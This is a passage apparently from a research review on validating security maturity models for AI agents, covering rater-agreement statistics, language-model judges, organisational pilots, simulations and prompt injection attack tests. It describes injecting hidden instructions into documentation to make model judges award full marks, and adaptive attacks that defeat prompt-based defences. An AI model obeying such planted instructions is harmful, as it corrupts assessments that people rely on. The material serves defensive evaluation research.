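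Simon and colleagues measured agreement on the level as well as on the ratings, as validating a maturity model requires. One assessor had 14 years of experience in the software industry and the other had 3, yet they agreed fairly well. But the same two people made every rating, at one pharmaceutical company, so the figures are better evidence about that pair than about assessors in general.

Simon and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives a one-step disagreement less weight than a larger one. This could mislead in a maturity model with gates, where the step from 2 to 1 may matter more than the step from 3 to 2. A study of such a model should report the number of disagreements at each gate alongside any weighted figure.

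Fixed rules can stop assessors from drawing different conclusions from the same scores. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) has an assessor score each AI security control from 0 to 3, then uses fixed, formally verified rules to turn the scores into a judgement of how feasible each attack is. Two assessors could still read the evidence differently and give different scores.

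*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) had raters score 21 factors for each threat, then calculated the severity band from their scores. The raters didn't see the bands, so they couldn't adjust their scores to reach a familiar one. The calculated band matched the band from an earlier single rating in 111 of 120 cases. This level of agreement is harder to achieve with a gate, because a disagreement about one factor may not change a band calculated from many.

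Therrien and Hastings surveyed 17 security maturity assessors but reported no agreement coefficient. Twelve had seen assessors sample evidence inconsistently, either occasionally or very frequently, and 12 said their assessment organisation provided no sampling method. Only 5 blamed unclear or inconsistent sampling for problems in an assessment. Most wanted more guidance but opposed fixed percentages.

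Researchers usually describe a kappa with a word from a published scale, but the scales differ. On one common scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". On the process-assessment scale in *An Architecture Process Maturity Model of Software Product Line Engineering* (2015), anything above 0.78 is "excellent", so a kappa of 0.79 fits both descriptions. *Benchmarking Kappa* derived a scale from 70 process instances in seven organisations because the older scales came from medicine and the social sciences and might not suit software assessments. A developer can avoid relying on any of these scales by reporting how many agents changed level and by how much.

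### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa, in its basic form, compares two raters who have both rated every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters and with missing ratings, and its ordinal version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is how much different assessors' ratings of the same agent differ. The expected disagreement is how much ratings drawn at random from the whole set differ. Alpha is 1 if the assessors always agree, and 0 if their ratings of the same agent differ as much as randomly drawn ratings do.

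Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, gives 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions. Naik and colleagues label a control "experimental" if its alpha is lower. The cut-off is a convention, and no study has shown that maturity levels become dependable at 0.667.

Alpha falls sharply when nearly every agent gets the same rating, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Here are two invented sets of 100 agents. In both, two assessors decide whether each agent passes a gate, and each assessor gives the pass in half of their disagreements.

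| | Mixed agents | Agents that nearly all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessors pass the agent | 45 | 90 |
| Both fail it | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Simple agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Both fail the agent, when at least one does | 82% | 0% |

Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement and is less affected by prevalence. It gives the second set of ratings a better score, but that score may be too high, because the assessors in that set never agreed on which agent should fail. If the gate is meant to find unsafe agents, the last row is the most worrying.

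A real case from AgentStripes is more extreme. One control covers whether the developers keep the agent's instructions in one clear place. The language models gave 75 ratings of 2 and a single 1, and alpha was 0.00. With one differing rating among 76, the observed and expected disagreement are both 2 in 76, so alpha must be zero. The models may be excellent at rating this control, but testing that would require a sample that includes bad examples.

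A simpler scale doesn't necessarily raise agreement. When Simon and colleagues merged their four ratings into two, kappa for one attribute fell from 0.60 to 0 because almost no variation was left. A study can address this by including agents that plainly lack the control, even if someone has to build them for the study.

### The AgentStripes study

In Naik and colleagues' trial on 30 public agents, each panel had three judges, all language models from Anthropic's Claude family. A program chose files totaling up to 90,000 characters from the repository, and every judge saw the same selection. Judges had to support their ratings with quotes and were told to abstain if the control might be in a file they hadn't seen. The panel's rating was the median, and a control with fewer than two accepted ratings counted as unassessed.

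| | Same files, new panel | New panel, and different files for most agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 22 |
| Agents with the same level | 27 | 11 |
| Kappa for the level (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.00) | 0.09 (−0.24 to 0.42) |
| Alpha for controls that both panels rated | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Kappa for whether a gate control could be rated at all | 0.81 | 0.29 |

In the right-hand column, the alpha of 0.81 is well above the conventional 0.667 threshold, but agreement on the level is no better than chance. Both figures are correct. They differ because alpha leaves out the 116 controls that only one panel rated. A missing rating can change the level, because an agent can't get credit for passing a gate that the panel couldn't check.

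Naik and colleagues also calculated a simpler version of alpha that treats "unassessed" as a rating of its own. It was 0.80 with the same files and 0.63 with different ones. Anyone who reports alpha for a maturity model should publish this version too, or at least the number of controls excluded from alpha.

The second comparison changed both the panel and the files. The files are the more likely cause, because a new panel with the same files changed only 3 of 30 levels. A smaller test of nine agents supports this. Naik and colleagues put files whose names suggested safeguards at the front of the selection, which changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, compared with 6 of 54 when only the panel changed. But none of the nine agents' levels changed, so different files don't always lead to a different level.

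### Which gate decisions the judges agreed on

The three judges on the first panel agreed well overall, with an alpha of 0.85 across all controls. Alpha was below 0.667 for ten of the 40 controls, and three of those ten belong to gates. One of the three, whether someone else can run the agent, had an alpha of only 0.50, but the disagreement did not affect the gate result. Nearly every rating was a 2, and none was low enough to fail the gate.

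The other two are a real problem, as a comparison with two more dependable safety controls shows.

| Safety control | Alpha | AC1 for the gate decision | Both judges find a shortfall, when at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code runs in isolation | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Consequential actions need approval or another constraint | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Untrusted input is separate from instructions | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
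| Failures become visible | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The control on failures has the highest AC1 of the four, but it is the least reliable at identifying agents that hide their errors, which is the purpose of its gate. Its AC1 is high because most agents passed and the judges easily agreed on those. They rarely agreed on the exceptions.

The result for untrusted input is more worrying for the email company, because this control is the main defence in the model against prompt injection. If one judge finds a shortfall in this control, a second judge is more likely than not to miss it or disagree.

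### Levels that nobody could determine

Twelve of the 30 agents had no definite level. Nine had a range of 0 to 1, and three had a range of 1 to 2. No judge panel rated any basic control as absent, but because AgentStripes reports the lower end of each range, nine agents could seem to lack basic controls.

Naik and colleagues traced all 22 gaps at the gates, which affected 15 agents. In every case, the judges named material that was in the repository but not in their selection. Nineteen gaps came from missing code or data files, such as the one that sets an agent's step limit. The other three came from installation guides that the program had cut off at 6,000 characters.

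A human assessor would have opened the file. The judges saw a median of 11 files, while the agents had a median of more than 130. Letting judges request files would probably resolve many of the gaps, but two judges might request different files, so the study would have to measure agreement again.

The missing files also affect comparisons between agents. Agents with more controls assessed tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Well-engineered agents may be better organised and therefore easier to assess, or the program may have picked more useful files for the higher-scoring agents. These data can't separate the two explanations, so an agent's low score may partly reflect which files the program happened to pick.

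### Which settings decide the level

Even when assessors agree on every rating, the level they reach depends on the chosen weights and thresholds. A sensitivity analysis changes those settings and recalculates the levels from the same ratings, so it needs no further assessments.

When Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights, credits and similar settings, a median of 9 agents changed level based on score alone. The final levels hardly changed, because the gates kept nearly all the agents below the levels their scores alone would have given them.

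The thresholds were a different matter.

| Change to the rules | Final levels that change, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Vary weights, credits, level width and rules for incomplete assessments | At most 1 |
| Safety gate requires a rating of 1 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Gate for level 1 requires a rating of 2 instead of 1 | 9 |
| Documentation alone no longer passes a gate, except for the agent's purpose | 12 |

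Using the lower safety threshold raises the number of agents at level 2 from 1 to 14 without making any agent safer. When Naik and colleagues varied the thresholds along with everything else, the safety threshold accounted for 61% of the variation in how many levels changed, and the level 1 threshold for 37%.

These proportions could change for agents with evidence from runs, so the weights need another test once such agents are available.

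### Choosing a threshold

A developer should decide what each threshold is meant to separate before measuring agreement between assessors. For the safety gate, they could ask independent specialists which agents have a weakness serious enough to rule out a higher level, then see which threshold best reproduces those judgements. Attack tests would be better evidence than the specialists' judgements.

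Agreement alone is a poor guide to where to set a gate's threshold, because assessors agree perfectly when every agent passes. None of the judges on the first panel gave any agent a 0 for separating untrusted input. If the gate for that had required only a 1, the judges would have agreed on every decision because every agent would have passed.

Dropping the unreliable controls from the gates would also be a mistake, even though Naik and colleagues calculated that removing the two unreliable safety controls would change only two levels. Separating untrusted input is probably hard to rate partly because the tested definition of a score of 2 was loose. The stricter definition planned for the next version should be easier for two assessors to check, and it is more closely related to whether an attack succeeds.

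Assessors can also spend extra time where one rating decides the result. Nine of the agents at level 1 were there because of a single safety shortfall. A third assessor could recheck that one control for each agent, which takes far less work than repeating the assessment. Assessors should also recheck a few narrow passes. Otherwise rechecks can only raise levels, and developers will learn to ask for them.

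### Language models as assessors

Language models make these studies affordable. Few developers could pay experts to rate 40 controls on 30 agents three times and then repeat the study with a new panel. Language models are also fast, which is most useful for finding unclear criteria, since a developer can reword a control and see the effect on agreement the same day.

But all the judges came from one model family and used the same prompt, so they probably share mistakes. If they all mistake a safeguard that is off by default for one that is on, they will agree perfectly and be wrong. This could have happened, because the judges' instructions left out the rule that such safeguards score at most 1. Naik and colleagues also cite research in which models' judgments of whether code was correct agreed only weakly with test results.

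The judges' quotes offer some protection. A program confirmed that 99% of the first panel's quotes were in the cited files, near the stated lines, but it couldn't check whether a quote supported the rating. Naik and colleagues have designed a check in which two independent people would examine 300 quotes, but nobody has carried it out.

Automated assessors are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which mostly doesn't affect human assessors. A developer could hide a sentence in the documentation telling any language model that reads it to give full marks. The judges had instructions to treat such text as evidence and never as orders, which is much the same defence that the email agent relies on. Naik and colleagues have not yet tested this defence, and they don't claim that the judges are robust to such attacks.

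The study had no human raters, and the people who developed AgentStripes ran the study. They also revised the rules after seeing earlier results on the same agents. Nobody tested the agents in operation for the ratings, so the study did not measure agreement on levels 3 to 7, where assessors would have to judge run logs and attack tests.

The follow-up study that Naik and colleagues propose would have at least two human experts rate each agent without seeing the models' ratings, and would use models from at least two providers. It would also need more agents. With 30 agents, the kappa for the level had a margin of error of about 0.24. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.10 would take 30 × (0.24 ÷ 0.10)², or roughly 170 agents.

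Two experts rating all 40 controls on 170 agents would make 13,600 ratings in total. Rating only the nine gate controls would take 3,060. This would leave the score untested, but the score alone determined the level of only one agent in the first study, so it makes sense to start with the gates.

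## Piloting the model in organisations

In a pilot, a few organisations go through a full assessment before the maturity model's general release so that the developer can see what goes wrong. Most maturity models that rate organisations, including AI-ZTMM, depend on people's answers, whereas a language model can rate a repository without them. People misread questions, forget where the logs are and sometimes answer too generously.

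### What a pilot adds to desk work

Suppose the email company's operations manager reads the question "Do you check what the agent stores in memory?" in the questionnaire. The manager answers yes, thinking of the conversation history that staff can scroll through, but the developer who wrote the question meant the notes the agent keeps from one week to the next. A desk check would probably miss this misunderstanding, because the question is clear to anyone who already knows what it means.

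The evidence may also not exist. The company might have a working approval step but keep no record of who approved what. The developer then has to decide whether the company fails the control or the model should require different evidence.

A pilot also measures how long an assessment takes. The SANS Institute says its questionnaire takes about 10 minutes. Bhaladhare (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, chose 30 controls partly so that an assessment would fit into two or three hours. An assessment under BSIMM, a long-running model for software security, takes about a month of a consultant's work. Estimates made without a pilot can easily leave out the days someone spends looking for logs.

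Some scales barely separate organisations. Telukunta and colleagues used case studies, blog posts, talks and job advertisements to score 35 company deployments of agents. Twenty-eight had the same profile, with the lowest nonzero score on three of the framework's four layers and zero on the other. The deployments may really be that similar, or the documents may have left out security measures that were in place. The researchers counted anything the documents didn't mention as missing, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Interviews and inspections could show which explanation is right.

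A pilot can also show whether the results change what an organisation does. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), which presents a maturity model for responsible AI, warns that organisations may not know how to interpret a total score. The results were easier to use in a pilot described in *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026), which tested a scheme for choosing language models for software work. Under this scheme, failing certain criteria rules a language model out. Without that rule, a buyer might have picked a language model for its overall score of 7.13, even though it had failed a prompt injection test.

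### How to run one

1. Choose organisations that you expect to differ, for reasons that don't come from the maturity model, such as the results of recent attack tests. Keep them similar in size and industry if you can.
2. Write down the level you expect for each organisation and why. Don't show this to the assessors.
3. Have each organisation's staff complete the assessment without help, and record the hours they spend.
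4. Send in assessors who did not write the model. They read the documents, then interview staff, then inspect the live system, for example by sending the email agent a harmless test message that should trigger the approval step. They note each rating that changes along the way.
5. Log every question that needed explaining, and the explanation.
6. Compare the staff's scores with the assessors' scores, control by control.
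7. Ask the organisation what it plans to fix, once before it sees the result and once after. Check six months later what it did.

The developer should keep each person's original scores. The evaluators in *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* kept only their consensus scores, so nobody can calculate how closely their original scores matched.

The log in step 5 is often the most useful product of the pilot. If assessors at four of six companies had to explain what "memory" means, the developer should rewrite the question even if all six ratings were sensible, because later users will not have an assessor to explain it.

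### The Greek pilot

*A NIS Directive compliant Cybersecurity Maturity Assessment Framework* (Drivas, Chatzopoulou and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot of this kind. The NIS Directive is an EU law that requires operators of essential services, such as hospitals and airports, to secure their systems. Greek rules state the requirements in general terms, such as "suitable and relevant" measures, which makes compliance hard to monitor. The framework sorts controls into 20 categories and six levels, from 0 to 5, so that operators can assess themselves and the national authority can audit them.

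The team chose three operators that it expected to differ:

| Sector | Size | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Medium | Low |
| Digital infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Air transport | Large | High |

Three assessors carried out desk assessments, interviews and site visits. Two came from Greece's National Cyber Security Authority, and the third had helped develop the framework. The team then included the proposed improvements in the final version.

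This is a good design, but Drivas and colleagues don't report the levels that the three operators reached. The only result they show is for a fictitious organisation, so readers can't tell whether the framework put the operators in the expected order.

Even if the scale had ranked the three organisations in the expected order, this would have been weak evidence for it, because a random ranking would match that order, one of six possible, 17% of the time. With six organisations, two at each expected level, the chance falls to 1 in 90. The operator with the highest expected maturity was also the only large one, so a scale that simply gave larger organisations higher scores could also have ranked it first. An assessor who helped to write the framework is less likely than an outsider to notice unclear wording.

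A pilot in three organisations is more likely to expose common faults than rare ones. If a question confuses 30% of organisations, there is a 66% chance that it will confuse at least one of the three. If it confuses 10%, the chance is only 27%, and raising it to 65% takes ten organisations.

At least one fault seems to have remained after the Greek pilot. In the published scale, Level 0 includes requirements that an organisation has met "only partially or ad hoc", while Level 1 is for implementation that is "partial or reactive". A half-finished control fits both levels. An operator with low maturity should have many such controls, so a log of the assessors' questions might have revealed the overlap.

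### A rehearsal with invented organisations

A developer can find some faults in a maturity model before asking anyone to take part in a pilot. Bhaladhare wrote policies, risk registers, test reports and other documents for three fictitious organisations, and set the expected range for every score in advance. A language model then assigned the scores.

| Intended maturity | What the documents contained | Score |
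|---|---|---|
| Low | No evidence for 7 of 30 controls | 23% |
| Moderate | A document for every control, each with one gap | 33% |
| High | Board-approved policies, outside attack tests, monitoring data | 71% |

The scores came out in the right order, although the first two are close together. Two people also rated all 90 controls and gave the same score to 72.2% of them. They had seen the expected ranges, which could have made their ratings more alike, but not the language model's scores. Because the same person designed the scale and wrote the documents, the evidence was probably tidier than a real company's.

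### Models built from observation

Some developers study organisations first and build the model from what they find. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) began in 2008 as a record of what companies do to secure their software. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *First Databased Security Maturity Model Released* (2009), BSIMM's creators interviewed nine companies, chosen from 35 whose software security programmes they considered the most successful in the world.

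*Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) explains how the data are gathered today. Assessors hold about 20 interviews at each company, with the software security group and with people whose work it affects. They record which activities on a fixed list are present, and give the company a scorecard that compares it with similar companies. By April 2020 they had made 322 assessments of 211 companies. Every participant must have a software security group, so the data exclude companies without one.

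The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organisations, which have about 223,700 developers and 91,200 applications according to the company's announcement (Black Duck, 2026). For the first time, the list of activities did not change between editions. AI influenced how companies used the list. 12% more were ranking risks to decide where code written by language models is safe to use, and 10% more had added custom rules to their code review tools to catch faults typical of such code. Some of these increases may come from a change in participants, since the previous edition covered 121 firms.

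This method has the advantage of listing only activities that companies have managed to do, and repeated assessments show the order in which companies take them up. Weir and colleagues found that, among the 70 companies assessed more than once, the 12 most common developer activities also tended to come first. Someone building a maturity model for agent security has no comparable data to support the order of its levels.

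BSIMM describes what companies do, and common practices can be useless. The original nine companies were chosen for their success, with no unsuccessful ones for comparison. If all nine had run an annual security quiz, it would have looked like a good practice even if every company that suffered a disastrous breach had run one too. Weir and colleagues argue that large companies with much to lose are probably worth copying. That is a reasonable place to start, but companies also copy each other, and a scorecard that shows what others do encourages more copying.

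Between assessments, mandatory code review for all projects was among the five activities companies most often adopted (20%) and the five they most often dropped (13%). Weir and colleagues think companies dropped activities partly because developers were taking over responsibility from security specialists. The counts alone can't show whether security improved or worsened.

Another problem, raised by a contributor to the Secure Coding mailing list, is that an activity can be present in an organisation without every team doing it. A company with five agents might require approval for risky actions in only one of them. An assessor could correctly record that the company has an approval step, but that record would not show that the other four agents lack one.

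### What exists for AI

No organisation appears to have published results from using the Cloud Security Alliance, OWASP or SANS models in 2026. When the Alliance released its model in May, Mogull invited organisations to apply it to their own programmes and report what was unclear, too strict, too lax or missing. That amounts to an open pilot, but without expected levels or outside assessors. The AI-ZTMM paper reports no deployment either.

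Naik and colleagues list several related models that have little field evidence. The Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has only been tested in simulation. A model of how codebases support AI-assisted development is based on one practitioner's experience over four months. AdversLLM, a 2024 framework for applications built on language models, scores practices from 0 to 5. Its assessment form covers both the maturity of practices and the defences in place, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Framework Aims to Mitigate Risks of Large Language Models in Business*. AdversLLM's developers compared two companies, but this provides little evidence of whether the scale is right, because any scale will rank one company above the other unless they tie.

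Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) made a larger comparison in *Agentic AI in Industry*. They interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development and placed each company on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Highest practice in regular use | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individuals use their own AI tools | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides AI assistants | 7 |
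| 2 | Agents carry out specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | People direct agents that delegate to each other | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor and repair software by themselves | 0 |

The researchers counted only practices in regular use and recorded experiments separately. A security pilot should do the same, because an approval step that one team is trying out does not protect the company. The researchers assigned levels based on what participants said, often with one person speaking for a large company, and did not inspect the systems. No company was at Level 4 or 5, so the study can't show whether the descriptions of those levels work.

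The scale also measures adoption rather than security. One Level 1 company avoided using AI to generate embedded code because its staff found the results hard to review. That caution may well have made its products safer, but it does not raise the company's level.

Recruiting more companies is feasible. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, draws on a pilot in which over 30 companies tested real AI applications. The pilot tried out testing methods, not a maturity model, but a maturity model's developer could approach the same kinds of companies.

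### How far to trust self-scores

An Australian audit of 18 government bodies, reported in iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*, shows why a pilot needs outside assessors. Five of the bodies had rated themselves at "managing", the maturity level that government policy required, but only one had appropriate evidence for it. Nobody could rely on the other four ratings, although some of those bodies may have had the controls and lacked only the records.

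In *Cyber Resilience*, an earlier audit by the Australian National Audit Office, two of three bodies had assessed themselves accurately. The auditors warned that shortcomings in the maturity model itself could lead organisations to overstate their compliance by accident.

Often nobody independently checks what organisations report about their own security. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) reports that 59% of the state agencies that reported on their compliance had no independent assurance of what they reported. In Britain, an official told MPs that the government was "probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment", according to Computer Weekly. The British government's GovAssure scheme, which began in April 2023, adds an independent review. NIK, Poland's state audit office, cites British figures showing that departments assessed 72 critical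 systems themselves and reviewers examined 58 of them. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that the reviews found several fundamental controls at low levels of maturity across departments.

*Threefold model for AI Readiness* (2025) provides a counterexample from AI. Six Finnish healthcare companies placed themselves at levels 1 to 3 of a scale for AI use, and the researchers judged their answers "rather honest". However, the researchers compared the ratings with what the same companies had told them about their use of AI, which is a fairly weak test. The companies also had little to gain from a higher level, whereas a supplier whose contract depends on reaching "Advanced" has an incentive to overrate itself.

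### Capping a score by its evidence

One remedy is to limit the score a claim can earn without proof, as the SANS Institute does with its cap of 2 out of 5 for undocumented claims. Here is how the rule might work for the email company, with invented scores:

| Control | Self-score | What the team can show | Score after the cap | Assessor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before customer data goes out | 4 | Log of approvals | 4 | 4 |
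| List of permitted recipients | 4 | A policy | 4 | 1: the setting is off |
| Separate account with limited access | 3 | Nothing in writing | 2 | 3: the settings confirm it |
| Check on what the agent stores in memory | 3 | Nothing in writing | 2 | 0: no such check |

The cap makes the memory score more accurate but still leaves it two points too high. It also lowers the score for the separate account, which was already correct. The score for permitted recipients stays three points too high, because having a policy is enough to avoid the cap. The cap is meant to remove the need to rely on the company's honesty, but the company applies it to its own scores, so that need remains.

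A stricter cap requires stronger evidence for each higher score. Bhaladhare links the lower part of a 0-to-5 scale to examining documents, the middle to interviews and the top to tests. AgentStripes is stricter still, since a release cannot rise above level 2 without evidence from runs. Under either rule, the policy on permitted recipients could not earn a 4 by itself. The drawback is that small companies with good habits but few records will score low, so a pilot should count how often assessors find that a control works even though its score was capped.

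Asking for specifics can also help. Yigit Ozkan and Spruit's questionnaire for small firms asks whether the firm regularly reviews who has access to its systems, then how often, and then when it last did so. Almost any firm can say yes to the first question, but if it then answers "every month" and gives a date from last year, the assessor knows to look more closely at its access reviews.

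## Testing whether higher levels mean fewer successful attacks

Even if outside assessors agree that the email company is at "Advanced", and its logs and settings confirm the rating, the head of security can't say whether hostile emails succeed less often at Advanced than at Initial. That is a question of predictive validity, and there are three main ways to study it.

| Design | What the researcher compares | What a good result supports | Main weakness |
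|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented organisations at different levels, inside a program | The developer's assumptions lead to the developer's conclusion | The assumptions may be wrong |
| Controlled attack test | One agent, set up at each level in turn, under the same attacks | The added controls stopped those attacks | Real attackers and real workplaces differ from the test |
| Observation | Real organisations or releases at different levels | Higher levels go with fewer incidents in practice | Something other than the level may explain the difference |

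### Simulating organisations at each level

*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) presents the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels and covers twelve governance domains. It mainly addresses agent sprawl, the uncontrolled spread of agents that duplicate each other, lack an owner or collect permissions they don't need.

Acharya ran 750 simulations across five business scenarios and the five maturity levels, which is 30 per combination if the runs were spread evenly. Companies at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than companies at Level 1, 94.3% less sprawl, and a 32.6% higher rate of effective task completion. The differences between levels were statistically significant (p < 0.001) and very large.

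In any such program, a developer has to write the rule linking the level to the number of incidents, and the result can't be more reliable than that rule. If the developer assumes that each level has half the incidents of the level below, Level 5 will have 94% fewer incidents than Level 1 (1 − 0.5⁴), whatever happens in real companies.

Statistical significance doesn't help here, because the p-value shrinks as the developer adds runs, and another thousand runs take almost no effort. Acharya also reports values of Cohen's d above 2.0, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, but in a simulation the program determines both the difference and the spread. For comparison, if real companies at one level had a 10% chance of an incident each year and companies at the next had 5%, d would be only about 0.19, although halving the risk would be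 an excellent result.

### Tracing a simulated result back to its assumptions

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) lists the assumptions behind a similar simulation, so readers can check where the result comes from. The simulation covered three healthcare organisations over six months under four kinds of governance, with 1,000 runs for each combination. Each month, an agent might lose its owner, drift from its approved task or receive a prompt injection. Prakash and colleagues assumed that their proposed framework would detect 78% to 92% of these events, that a generic risk framework would detect 25% to 50%, and that none would be detected without governance.

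They also assumed that the proposed framework would start at 50% of its full effectiveness and reach 97% by the sixth month, averaging 78%. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by 78% gives 61% to 72%. In the simulation, the framework detected 62% to 74% of events and reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. The output is therefore close to what anyone could have calculated from the inputs.

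Prakash and colleagues also tested other assumptions. When they made each event 1.5 times as likely and doubled the growth in agents, the framework still reduced incidents by 56%. This is weak reassurance, because extra events raise the number of incidents with and without the framework, so the percentage reduction hardly changes. The results depend much more on how effective the framework is assumed to be. When its effectiveness stalled at 74%, the incident rate was 0.186 per agent per month instead of 0.111.

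To reach maturity Level 2, an organisation must have at most 0.10 incidents per agent per month, and for Level 4 the limit is 0.02. Higher levels therefore have fewer incidents by definition, so a developer who wants to test whether levels predict incidents has to leave incident rates out of the criteria for each level.

Prakash and colleagues rightly call their results projections. Simulations can show which assumptions most need real data. In theirs, an outage of the central control system multiplied incidents by about 2.8, so a hospital that plans to depend on such a system should find out how often it fails.

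### Attacking the same agent at each level

In a controlled attack test, the researcher changes the controls and keeps everything else the same. For the email agent, the procedure could be:

1. Fix the language model, tools, customer data and tasks.
2. Translate each level's requirements into settings for this agent.
3. Run the same attacks at every level, in several wordings and with repeats.
4. Run ordinary tasks at every level too, because an agent that refuses everything also stops every attack.
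5. Judge success from what happened, such as whether the customer list reached an outside address, and not only from the agent's reply.
6. Publish the results for each attack as well as the average.

Nguyen and Husain (2026) used much of this design in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Their system protects agents that work with other organisations' agents, and they tested it in a simulated group of universities. They ran 14 attack cases with no defence, then added four layers of controls one at a time. The layers check the caller's identity, its certificate, whether the agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions, and whether each database action is allowed. They tried five wordings of each attack case three times on each of five language models, for 75 trials per case.

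| Share of attempts stopped (%) | No defence | Identity | + Certificates | + Approved set-up | + Action rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no account | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Language model secretly replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Insider requests a bulk export | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
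| Average of all 14 cases | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with the full system (92%) as without it (91%), so the controls did not work by making the agents less able to do those tasks.

The results also show the value of testing several language models. With no defence, two models never stopped the prompt injection, while another stopped it 93% of the time. A researcher who tested only one model could easily have mistaken that model's behaviour for the effect of a control. The effectiveness of checks in ordinary software depended much less on the model.

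### Problems with the layered experiment

The average of 84% depends on the choice of attacks. Nguyen and Husain chose 14 cases that focus on the boundaries their system checks, and only one is prompt injection. If half the attacks on the email company were prompt injections and the rest were an even mix of the other 13 cases, the system would stop about 69%, up from 47% with no defence. A company should therefore weight the results by how often it expects each attack.

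For three cases, Nguyen and Husain ran only the undefended agent and the layer meant to stop the attack, and inferred the results in the other columns. This matters little, because containment still rose from 40% to 80% on the 11 cases they measured in full.

The scoring is a bigger concern. Five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped, and four of them were also among the models under test. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, so one biased judge would rarely have changed a result, but several judges could have made the same mistake.

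Some trials with no defence or only the identity check also produced empty replies because calls to the language model failed. An empty reply leaks nothing, so these failures may have made the less protected agents look safer. This could help explain why containment of the insider attack fell from 96% to 77% as Nguyen and Husain added layers. With 75 independent trials per column, chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large, although they treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise.

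The 75 trials were probably not independent, since three attempts with the same wording on the same model tend to end the same way. With an assumed correlation of 0.8 between those attempts, the 75 trials would provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

The experiment added the layers in only one order, so it can't show whether the later ones need the earlier ones. To find out, a researcher could test the action rules alone. The same method would test the claim in a maturity model that Advanced controls depend on Initial ones.

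Some useful controls would also show no benefit in a test that counts only stopped attacks. Nguyen and Husain's fifth layer keeps a tamper-evident log and flags any request that combines private data from two offices, but it blocks nothing. A test of levels that add logging or incident response should also measure how quickly someone notices an attack and how much damage the attack does.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

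Nguyen and Husain wrote their attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else. An attacker who adapts can do much better than one who doesn't, but even an attacker who learns nothing, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that add markers or reminders to the language model's prompt. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but when the researchers searched for attacks that worked against each defence, the success rate rose above 95%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a likely reason for such gaps: developers had generally designed and tested these defences against fixed sets of handmade attacks.

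Testing with only fixed attacks can put a maturity model's levels in the wrong order. Suppose an email agent relies on a warning in its prompt at one level, while at another level software limits who can receive its messages. In an invented test, fixed attacks succeed 1% of the time against the warning and 5% against the software limit. Adaptive attacks succeed 95% of the time against the warning and 8% against the limit. A researcher who ran only the fixed attacks would recommend the warning, even though it is the weaker defence.

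Some defences do withstand repeated attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to invent and improve attacks over hundreds of rounds. It tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked replies before users received them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that the filter works against that attacker. But the attacks built on each other and so weren't independent trials, which means the result doesn't show that the filter fails less than once in 15,000 attempts.

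To compare levels fairly, the researcher should let the attacker adapt to each level separately, with the same number of attempts or hours at each. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent. The study also tries attacks developed against a different agent. This is useful because criminals can practise on their own copy of a popular product. Baek and colleagues found few adaptive tests of defences in the studies they reviewed, and those studies measured success in different ways, so combining their results would not make up for the shortage.

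AgentStripes has the same weakness at its higher levels. It requires at least twenty held-out prompt injection cases, which prevents simple memorising, but it doesn't require the attacks to adapt to the agent. Even for attacks of the same kind, twenty independent failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

### Comparing real organisations

Observation avoids the artificial setting of a test, but real organisations differ in many ways besides their level.

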